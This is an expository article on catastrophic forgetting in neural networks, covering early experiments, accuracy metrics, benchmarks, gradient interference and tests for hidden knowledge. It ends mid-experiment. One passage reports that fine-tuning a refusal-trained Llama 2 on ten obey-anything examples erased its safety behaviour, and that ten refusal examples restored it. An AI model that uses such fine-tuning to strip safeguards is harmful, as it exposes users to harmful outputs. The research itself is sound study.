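# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and Bayesian generative regularisation

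## What it means for a neural network to forget

Catastrophic forgetting is an artificial neural network's sudden loss of a learned ability, caused by training the network on something else. For example, a network that reads handwritten 0s and 1s almost without error can lose the ability to read a 0 after brief training on 2s and 3s. Psychologists who used small networks as models of human memory described the effect in 1989. It still makes it difficult to update a trained network with new data alone. Research on such updating is called continual learning.

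### Weights, loss and shared layers

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. An image goes in as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each possible label, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. Writing $f_k(x)$ for the score of label $k$ on image $x$:

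$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If an image gets a score of 2 for "0" and a score of 0 for "1", the probabilities come to about 88% and 12%.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the image is a 0 and 2.13 if it is a 1. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and each update moves the weights in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F(w)$, where $F$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Only the examples included in $F$ affect these updates.

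In continual learning, a network trains on a series of tasks, each consisting of a dataset and the predictions to learn from it. Often all tasks share the network's lower layers, and each task has its own small output layer, called a head. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Bayesian Generative Regularization*, write $\theta_S$ for the shared weights and $\theta_t$ for the head of task $t$. The shared layers turn pixels into features such as strokes and loops, and the head uses these features to predict a label.

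### From 0 and 1 to 2 and 3

Researchers often study forgetting by splitting MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into pairs. The network learns to distinguish 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. In sequential training, it never sees the earlier pairs again. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025) write this procedure as an algorithm in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*. Training on the second task starts from the final weights of the first, and this is the only link between the tasks.

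When training switches to 2s and 3s, the network still classifies 0s and 1s as well as before. The damage starts with the first updates on the new digits. If each pair of digits has its own head, those updates don't change the 0/1 head, but they change the shared layers, so the head soon receives features it was never fitted to. If a single head covers all the digits, the updates also push down the scores for 0 and 1, because no training image is now labelled 0 or 1.

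Taheri and colleagues ran this experiment with 50 training images for the first pair and plotted the rise in the first pair's loss at every step of training on the second, averaged over 15 runs. The rise was generally smaller when the second pair had more training images. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested accuracy on the first task after every update and saw it fall sharply just after the switch. They also trained their networks on a small store of old examples, and accuracy partly recovered. Without such a store, nothing in the loss would restore accuracy on the first task.

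A model with two weights can show how forgetting happens. Suppose that any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ solve the first task, any weights with $w_1 = 3$ solve the second, and both tasks use squared error. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent on the first task ends at (1, 1). Gradient descent on the second task then raises $w_1$ to 3 but doesn't change $w_2$, which has no effect on the second loss. The weights are now (3, 1), which sum to 4 instead of 2, so the model does badly on the first task. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, and gradient descent on the sum of the two losses reaches them.

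Adding the losses together is joint training, or training on a mix of all tasks' data. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, stress that the same network that forgets the first task when trained on two in sequence can learn both when the examples alternate, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Joint training is therefore the usual upper reference point for methods against forgetting.

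Comparing a method with joint training may overstate how much the method forgets. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) trained networks on noisy MNIST images, first to separate odd from even digits and then small from large ones. An ensemble that preserved everything learned on each task beat plain sequential training, and that difference is due to forgetting. Joint training then beat the ensemble, because seeing both datasets together produced better features than seeing them apart. Some of the gap between a method and joint training may therefore have a cause other than forgetting, and protecting old weights will not close that part. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) note in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that even with joint training, accuracy on old tasks can dip temporarily when new data are added to a complete store of old data.

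### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Neural network researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but they expected the disturbance to be mild. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested forgetting in 1989 by training a network on school arithmetic. It had 28 input units, which encoded two digits and an operation, 50 hidden units, and 24 output units for the answer. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1 until it made no mistakes, then on the 17 that contain a 2. According to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the second set,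 to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15. When all the sums were presented in random order from the start, the network learned them.

McCloskey and Cohen compared forgetting in networks with forgetting in people. In an older psychology experiment, volunteers had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (for example, "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually, while a network given a similar exercise forgot it almost at once. Van de Ven and colleagues trace the word "catastrophic" to this contrast.

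*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) tested recognition in encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at their output. The networks were trained on items one after another, and they rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further learning also often made them worse at telling trained items from new ones, a failure not seen in the arithmetic case.

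Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, questioned whether the old knowledge was gone. They rebuilt the arithmetic network and removed the overlap between the two sets of sums, but performance still collapsed. The average number of ones sums correct, out of 16, fell to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on ones and threes together. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and 97.5% in five, and in the longer run the network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, so the weights evidently still held something useful. Hetherington and Seidenberg attributed the collapse to the rigid schedule of one block of sums followed by another, which they thought bears little resemblance to how children learn.

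They were partly right. French reports that later work found cases of deeper forgetting, and fast relearning is of little use to someone who no longer has the old examples. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that two groups confirmed in 2013 that catastrophic forgetting also occurs in modern deep networks.

Forgetting varies in severity. Taheri and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent can forget arbitrarily little when the tasks are unrelated, the noise is low, the training sets are large, training stops early and the network is wide enough. Their proof requires the number of hidden units to grow with the eighth power of the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, that would be more than $10^{23}$ units for a small MNIST image. Their experiments show similar trends at ordinary widths, but extra width alone never removed forgetting.

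### Keeping old abilities and learning new ones

Freezing every weight after the first task would prevent forgetting, but it would also stop the network from learning anything new. Researchers call the ability to retain earlier learning stability and the ability to take in new learning plasticity. Increasing one tends to reduce the other, which is known as the stability-plasticity trade-off. French attributes this trade-off to the network's use of a single set of shared weights for everything it has learned, which lets it generalise to new inputs but also lets new learning overwrite old.

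A low forgetting score therefore proves little by itself. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses the term intransigence for the opposite failure, in which strong protection leaves a network unable to learn the new task. In the toy example, holding $w_1$ at 1 preserves the first task but prevents the network from learning the second. Moving $w_1$ only halfway, to 2, gives wrong outputs on both tasks. Raising $w_1$ to 3 and lowering $w_2$ by 2 solves both, but a method needs some record that the first task fixed only the sum of the two weights to find this solution.

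### Why not retrain on everything

Joint training on all the data so far would avoid most of this forgetting, and it is normal practice in industry. Van de Ven and colleagues write that companies periodically retrain whole networks from scratch on old and new data, because training on the new data alone does not work and even continuing to train the existing network on both often gives disappointing results. Each update takes a lot of computing, and a phone or sensor that has to learn on the spot cannot retrain this way at all.

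Old data are sometimes unavailable. Chen and colleagues cite privacy regulation such as the EU's GDPR, under which a company may lose access to earlier customers' records. They also claim that methods which store old data violate the GDPR, which is broader than their argument needs. Labelled data for an old task may be gone by the time a new task appears. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, also cites security as a reason.

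Such cases lack a summary of the old data that can stand in for them. Probability theory provides one, which an example with two coins can explain. A friend owns a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads three times in four, and picks one of them at random. Before any flips, the probability that it is the bent one is 50%, which is called the prior. On Monday the coin lands heads twice, which has probability 1/4 for the fair coin and 9/16 for the bent one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the bent coin an updated probability, or posterior, of 9/13, about 69%. On Tuesday the coin lands tails once. With Monday's posterior as Tuesday's prior, the same calculation gives 9/17, about 53%. Starting from 50% and using all three flips at once gives the same result. Monday's flips are no longer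 needed, because the 69% already contains all the information they gave about the coin. Adel describes Bayesian continual learning in the same way, with the weights of a network in place of the coin and tasks in place of days, though for a real network the posterior is far too complicated to compute exactly.

### Three families of remedy

Most surveys sort the practical methods into three families. Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that discourages changes likely to harm performance on earlier tasks. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Architectural methods give tasks their own parts of the network, either by adding new parts or by reserving some of the existing ones. The boundaries are partly a matter of choice, and van de Ven and colleagues count six approaches, treating penalties on weights and penalties on outputs as separate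 ones.

Researchers usually study regularisation under two restrictions, which Chen and colleagues state explicitly. First, the method may not store old data, so during task $t$ it has only the dataset $D_t$. Second, the network has a fixed size. Chen and colleagues give each task its own head, so for them the second restriction applies only to the shared layers, which may not grow or change structure.

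The first rule stops a method from storing all the old data, which would turn the problem back into joint training. The second stops it from adding a separate network for every task, which, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, would eliminate forgetting where the network always knows which task it faces. The first rule also suits settings with tight limits on memory or privacy, where *SPARS* (2026) notes that replay is hard to use. A method that obeys both rules can carry forward only the weights and what it has recorded about them, such as an importance score for each weight or a probability distribution over its value.

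## Measuring how much has been forgotten

Researchers measure forgetting with a table of test accuracies. Each task has its own test images, which the network never trains on. After training on each task, researchers test the network on that task and all earlier ones. They keep the old test images even when the method is not allowed to store old data. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) represents the table as a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$.

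### Scores from the accuracy table

Suppose a network learns three tasks in turn, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 98 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 80 | 97 | |
| After training on task 3 | 62 | 85 | 96 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. With $T$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

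Here it is (62 + 85 + 96)/3 = 81. Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each old task with the accuracy just after the network learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Task 1 lost 36 points and task 2 lost 12, so backward transfer is −24. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting with the best earlier accuracy instead:

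$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,i} - R_{T,i}\right)$$

In the example this comes to 24, the same size as backward transfer, because the network did best on both old tasks right after training on them. The two differ in a case described by Chaudhry and colleagues, where accuracy on a task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer is −0.2 because it is measured from the initial 0.7.

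Papers use the same names for different scores. In *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), "backward transfer" is the average of the entries below the diagonal, so the network in the example would score +75.7 there and −24 in another paper. *Continual-NExT* (2026) subtracts the best earlier accuracy from the final one, so its forgetting scores are negative. Forward transfer, which is meant to measure how much earlier tasks help later ones, has at least two definitions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the accuracy on a task before the network has trained on it and subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) takes the accuracy just after training on a task and subtracts that of a separate network trained on that task alone.

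A table with one row per task also misses changes between rows, such as the sharp drop and partial recovery in accuracy that De Lange and colleagues saw just after a task switch. Testing more often fixes this. A harder problem is that a network can lose accuracy on a task without losing the knowledge behind it. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a network adapts to a task from a few examples.

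### How a good average can hide a failure

The mean of the diagonal, 97 in the example, measures how well the network initially learned each task. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calls this learning accuracy. Average accuracy equals learning accuracy plus $(T-1)/T$ times backward transfer, which here is 97 − 16 = 81.

A second network could also reach a final average of 81 by scoring 98 on the first task, 74 on the second and 71 on the third, and keeping those scores. It has zero forgetting but high intransigence, and the final average doesn't show how it differs from the first network.

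Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence as the accuracy of a jointly trained network on the newest task minus the accuracy of the continually trained one. They tested networks on split digits, with a single output head for all ten digits. With plain sequential training, the network forgot 62 points and ended with an average accuracy of 38.0%. With a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, it forgot 8 points and reached 55.8%. However, its accuracy on the last pair of digits was 77 points below that of joint training, compared with 29 points below for plain sequential training.

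Results for Path Integral, another penalty method in the same experiments, show that a forgetting score can be misleading on its own. When Chaudhry and colleagues let the method store ten images of each old digit, forgetting rose from 11 points to 24, but average accuracy also rose, from 57.6% to 78.7%, because the network could now learn the new digits.

Training a separate network for each task is an easy way to get zero forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did this with small networks on 20 tasks made from rotated digits. The networks forgot nothing, but they averaged 56% accuracy after one pass through the data, against 83% for joint training. A forgetting score is informative only if the network learned something to begin with, so *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) checks that its model beats a simple frequency-based predictor on every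 test domain.

### Three questions about the same digits

Scores also depend on what the network must predict and what information it receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task identity with each image. In domain-incremental learning it doesn't, but all tasks share the same possible outputs, so it doesn't need this information. In class-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task identity either, and it must choose among all the classes seen so far.

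Split MNIST, the sequence of digit pairs, can be used for all three scenarios. Suppose a network has trained on all five pairs in turn and then receives an image of a 1. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sets out what the network must work out about the image in each scenario. The accuracies below come from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, who drew the digit pairs at random.

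| Setting | Question | Output layer | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This is from the 0/1 task: is it a 0 or a 1? | Five heads with two outputs each | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair? | One head with two outputs | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | One head with ten outputs | 19.9% | 98.2% |

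The images and hidden layers are the same in every row, and joint training does well in all three. Without protection against forgetting, the class-incremental score is almost exactly what a network would get by recognising the last pair and getting everything else wrong. The domain-incremental score is about what a network would get with perfect accuracy on the last pair and 50% accuracy on the other four.

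Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, explain the difference with an example. A network recently trained on 7s may label a 1 as a 7. If the test allows only 0 or 1 as answers, it can't make that mistake. They also trained networks with one head for all ten digits and, only at test time, blocked every output outside the correct pair. Methods that had forgotten the old digits in the ten-way test then appeared to remember them.

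Many papers label their tests "multi-head" or "single-head" instead of task-, domain- or class-incremental. Van de Ven and Tolias object that these terms describe the network's output layer, not the test conditions, and a single-head result could be either domain- or class-incremental. Chen and colleagues use a single head on Permuted MNIST and separate heads on Split MNIST.

### The benchmarks

Every task in Permuted MNIST contains all ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a fixed random order specific to that task. Because the labels stay the same, it is usually a domain-incremental test. Farquhar and Gal consider it an unrealistic best case. Shuffled digits don't resemble the network's earlier inputs, so its predictions are uncertain, whereas in real settings new inputs often resemble old ones and the network makes confident mistakes. They compare the shuffle to randomly rewiring all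 the sensors on a Mars rover. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* that simple baselines generally scored as well on shuffled digits as on split ones, or better, despite the larger number of tasks and classes. Van de Ven and colleagues reported that by 2022 researchers seldom used the benchmark because they thought it too artificial.

Split MNIST with separate heads is easy because the network only has to distinguish between two known digits at a time. Farquhar and Gal found that all the methods they compared looked similarly good on it. They recommend the version with one ten-way head as a basic test because it has more than two tasks, the tasks resemble each other, and the network isn't told which task an input comes from.

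Split Fashion-MNIST uses small grey images of clothing instead of digits. Chen and colleagues pair T-shirt with trouser, pullover with dress, coat with sandal, shirt with sneaker, and bag with ankle boot. With a separate head for each pair, the network never has to distinguish a coat from a pullover or a shirt from a T-shirt, which look far more alike than a coat and a sandal.

The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) has colour photographs of 200 species. Chen and colleagues took the 100 species with the most images and divided them at random into ten tasks, each made up of five two-way choices. They trained on 40 images per species and validated on 10. Most species have fewer than 100 images, which leaves fewer than 50 for testing. They also used the outlines supplied with the dataset to turn every background black, since their generative method would otherwise have to model the background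 too. This removes much of the clutter in ordinary photographs, but it can't be done for images without outlines.

Split CIFAR divides CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in 100 classes, into groups of classes, though the details vary between papers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks of five classes and showed each image once. Van de Ven and colleagues used ten tasks of ten classes and first trained the network's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, on similar images from CIFAR-10. They then froze those layers, which prevented forgetting in much of the network.

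### Reference points

A score of 81% means little unless we also know what the same network scores with no protection against forgetting and when trained on all the data. The first four rows below are from Chen and colleagues, and the last is the task-incremental result from van de Ven and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 37% | 99.3% |
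| Split MNIST | 90% | 99.1% |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 74.6% | 99.3% |
| CUB birds | 65.2% | 88.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 78.8% |

The lower figure, the accuracy after plain sequential training, is surprisingly unstable. On Permuted MNIST with ten tasks and one shared head, van de Ven and Tolias got 78.5%, using a wider network and a learning rate ten times smaller than Chen and colleagues, who got 37%. Hsu and colleagues changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and its learning rate. On task-incremental Split MNIST, plain training reached 93.5% with Adam, the most common choice, and 98.1% with Adagrad. EWC scored 97.7%, so it appears clearly better than the Adam baseline but no better than the Adagrad one.

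Joint training isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy either. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores some old examples and corrects any update that would raise the loss on them. On the rotated digits, it reached 86% after one pass, three points above joint training.

A third reference point is the simplest form of replay, which uses a small random sample of stored images. Hsu and colleagues gave it as much memory as some penalty methods use to store information about the weights, enough for about 1,100 digit images. In the class-incremental test it scored 90.8%, against 19.7% for plain sequential training. Storing the pixels more compactly made room for 4,400 images and raised the score to 95.6%. Someone who may not keep old data can't use this method, but the comparison shows how much accuracy they lose.

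Task-incremental methods should also be compared with training a separate network for each task, which Farquhar and Gal argue would usually work better than continual learning. Van de Ven and colleagues made this comparison, keeping the total number of weights in the separate networks equal to that of a single network. The separate networks scored 99.6% on Split MNIST and 76.8% on Split CIFAR-100, and most continual learning methods scored lower. Van de Ven and colleagues still consider the task-incremental setting useful, because a good method could share what it learns between tasks and outperform separate networks.

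### Repeated runs and honest tuning

Results vary with the random starting weights, the order of the training images and the order of the tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues ran each digit experiment 20 times and reported standard errors, which estimate how far the average could be off by chance. For plain training in the domain-incremental test, the standard error was 1.7 points. Over 20 runs, that implies a single run typically landed about 7 points from the average. Three runs may not be enough. In *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning*, forward transfer was 0.60 with one random seed and about 0.30 with the other two. Chen and colleagues give no spread in their main table, so readers can't tell whether its smaller differences are more than chance.

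Tuning is a less visible source of error. Most methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually run the whole sequence of tasks with many settings and report the best final result. But this requires data from every task at once, which a continual learner is not supposed to have. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, list many studies that even tuned directly on the test data.

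Cha and Cho propose tuning on one dataset and testing on another that has the same number of tasks and classes. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, each with five class orders, then applied the best combination unchanged to new classes. Across more than 8,000 class-incremental experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance. In one case, they tuned on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and the newer methods generally did better than the older ones, as their papers had reported. On 100 different ImageNet classes, several of the newest methods did worse than methods from 2019 and 2020.

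Their experiments did not include EWC, so they don't show how much tuning has inflated its reported results. But Hsu and colleagues found a wide gap between the best and worst settings of EWC and related penalties, and they reported results for the best setting, as did Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Someone who has to protect a real system from forgetting could instead choose the penalty strength on a similar public dataset split into tasks, then use it unchanged on the real sequence.

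## Finding out why an ability was lost

A drop in a network's score shows that it has lost an ability, but not whether it has also lost the underlying knowledge. Sometimes the weights still hold that knowledge and a small correction restores the ability, but sometimes training has overwritten it and the network has to relearn it from old data. Understanding how training on one task damages performance on another helps to tell these cases apart.

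### How a step on one task changes the loss on another

Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains on task B. Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the two losses, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for their gradients at the current weights $w$. One step of gradient descent on task B changes the weights by $-\eta g_B$. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so:

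$$L_A(w - \eta g_B) - L_A(w) \approx -\eta \, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the step on task B raises the loss on task A, which researchers call interference, and if it is positive, the step lowers that loss. The formula leaves out curvature, the rate at which task A's gradient changes with the weights. Curvature adds about $\frac{\eta^2}{2} g_B^\top H_A g_B$ to the loss on task A, where $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_A$.

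The two-weight model from the first section illustrates this. Task A requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. Task B requires $w_1 = 3$ and has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 - 3)^2$. At the weights (1.2, 1), the gradients are (0.2, 0.2) for A and (−1.8, 0) for B, with dot product −0.36. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that a step on B will raise A's loss by 0.036. The step moves $w_1$ to 1.38 and raises A's loss by 0.052, from 0.020 to 0.072, which is more than predicted because the formula ignores curvature.

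Suppose the second task instead needs $w_1 - w_2 = 1$. Its gradient at the same weights is (−0.8, 0.8), and the dot product with A's gradient is −0.16 + 0.16 = 0. The step moves the weights to (1.28, 0.92). Their sum is still 2.2, so A's loss doesn't change, and training can continue until it solves the second task without harming the first.

The example starts at (1.2, 1) because at (1, 1), where training on task A ended, A's gradient is zero and the formula predicts no damage from any second task. But a step on B from (1, 1) moves the weights to (1.2, 1) and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.02. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives an exact expression for forgetting when training starts from task A's minimum. The forgetting is $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top \bar{H}_A \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights and $\bar{H}_A$ is a weighted average of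 the curvature of A's loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. In the example, training on B changes the weights by (2, 0), which gives a loss of 2 on task A.

Störk also shows when the damage is avoidable in a network with fixed features and a trainable linear output layer. The network can learn task B without getting worse at A if the weights can reach a solution to B by moving only in directions that don't affect A's outputs. If the tasks need different values in a direction they both use, some loss is inevitable. The toy tasks don't conflict in this way, because (3, −1) solves both.

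Optimisers such as Adam complicate the derivation because they combine the current gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained language models to classify texts by sentiment and then news by topic. In 13 runs, they measured how every update affected the probability that the model gave to the old answers. Summed over training, the current gradient protected that probability in all 13 runs, while the stored gradients lowered it. A check for interference should therefore take the dot product with the update that the optimiser applies.

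### What makes the damage larger

Interference grows as tasks conflict more. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied a second task step by step from a copy of the first to its exact reverse, which had the same inputs but opposite targets. As the task changed, the gradients went from aligned to opposed, and forgetting rose from none to its maximum. A task halfway between the two caused much less forgetting than the reversed one.

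The pattern is less simple with images. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) trained small networks on six tasks in turn, showing them each image once. Average backward transfer on Split CIFAR-100 was −22.4 points when the last task had the same classes as the first, and −26.5 when it shared none of them. But they note that Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found in 2021 that tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting, and that their theory cannot produce such a pattern.

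Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain the worst case through features, the patterns that a layer encodes. If the new task doesn't activate the old task's features, their gradient is zero and they don't change. If both tasks use the same features in the same way, the features should change little. The damage is greatest when the new task activates the old features but must use them differently. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a linear model, and found that shuffling pixels makes tasks differ in a relatively harmless way. This supports Farquhar and Gal's view that Permuted MNIST is a best case.

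Larger networks tend to forget less, if they have spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained language models of different sizes to the same loss on English text, then trained them on Spanish, and the larger models forgot less English. A model with only 6 million weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), lacked the capacity to do well in both languages, so any gain in Spanish made its English worse. Adding depth can increase forgetting, however. When Masip and colleagues added layers to a toy network without increasing what it could compute, it forgot more.

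Pretraining has mixed effects. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found that pretrained image networks lost almost none of the features that separate old classes. But Marek and colleagues found that the longer they pretrained a language model of fixed size, the more it forgot afterwards, which they attribute to dwindling capacity. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to another cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model where its loss curves more sharply. This makes $H_A$ in the derivation larger, so the same change in the weights does more harm.

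The learning rate of the later training also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues finetuned four language models, each with a billion weights, on examples of helpful dialogue. They compared versions of the same model that had reached the same training loss at different learning rates. The versions trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original. The toy example can't show this effect, because gradient descent on task B ends at (3, 1) at any learning rate that converges. A large network has many solutions to the new task, and the learning rate influences which one it reaches. However, Marek and colleagues found that below a certain point, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

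Longer training on the new task also usually causes more forgetting. When Cao and colleagues raised the number of images per task from 1,500 to 5,000, average accuracy on Permuted MNIST fell from 72.5% to 57.9%, and backward transfer went from +3.0 to −15.6. Taheri and colleagues generally saw less forgetting with more images in the second task. The results are compatible because Taheri and colleagues used plain gradient descent, in which extra images don't add updates, whereas in a single pass, more images mean more steps away from the old weights.

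### Testing whether the knowledge is still there

In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg found that their network relearned its sums quickly, an early sign that a network that fails at an old task may still store what it learned. Researchers now have several tests for this, most of which need some labelled examples of the old task.

A linear probe tests whether a network's internal features still separate the old classes. The tester freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on the activations that old examples produce in one layer, usually the last before the output. If the probe does well where the network's own output fails, the network has kept the features it needs. Lanzillotta and colleagues call a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a drop in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. They trained image classifiers with replay and varied how many old images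 they kept. A small store was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting disappeared only when the store approached the full old dataset. Many class boundaries fit a few stored images perfectly, but most of them are wrong for the other old images. The gap between shallow and deep forgetting was much smaller when each task had its own output head.

A good probe score may also mean that the features are general enough for a new classifier to learn the old task from them, even if the network itself never learned it. Running the same probe on a network that was never trained on the old task would show how much of the score comes from general features.

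The tester can also retrain only the network's output layer on old examples. If that restores accuracy, the fault was in the output layer, and retraining has fixed it. Masip and colleagues tried a version that needs no retraining. They trained an image network on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate output layer for each pair, and tracked how its most important features moved. They then rebuilt the old output layers to match the features' new positions. This restored accuracy for the first pair but hardly at all for the others. They concluded that the network now encoded most of the features more weakly. The demonstration was small, and its method of tracking features was approximate.

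Briefly retraining the whole network can reveal knowledge that training a new output layer would miss. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At various points, they took a copy of the model, retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Facts about one invented person can't be worked out from facts about another, so a high score must come from knowledge the model still held. Copies taken during the first 150 steps scored almost 100%, and the copy taken at the end scored 96%.

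Zheng and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it on ten examples that teach a model to obey any instruction. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. They call such cases spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps its knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task.

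This kind of forgetting is still hard to prevent. In the experiment with invented people, accuracy on the old questions was 11% after plain sequential training and 13% with EWC. Zheng and colleagues got 44% by freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early, and 77% by replaying 20% of the old data. All four runs learned the new questions almost perfectly. EWC's importance scores correlated only weakly with where the damaging changes occurred, so its penalty largely missed them.

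Looking at how a model ranks possible answers can show whether it has kept some of an old ability, and it requires no retraining. The model may still rank the correct old answer above the other old answers but rank an unrelated word higher than all of them. Ruscio and colleagues saw this in one of their models, Pythia-410M, after it had trained on news topics. They ran it with three random seeds, using different answer words for the two tasks. In every run, it scored zero on the old sentiment task when any word could be the answer. When it had to choose between the two old answers, it scored 63%, 78% and 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so it had kept little of the ability in the first run and rather more in the other two.

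### Forgetting that reverses itself

The most detailed account of hidden knowledge is *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026), by Palit, Draye and colleagues. It builds on the work of Zheng and colleagues and on *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model has apparently lost. Trying other prompts is therefore one of the easiest tests. In both earlier studies, a prompt or old examples brought the ability back. Palit and colleagues asked whether training on new data alone could do it.

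Researchers pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 4,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as birthplace and employer. For every attribute, they split the possible answers at random into two lists. The first 2,000 people took their answers from list 1 and the other 2,000 from list 2. Once the network recalled every fact, they trained it on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again.

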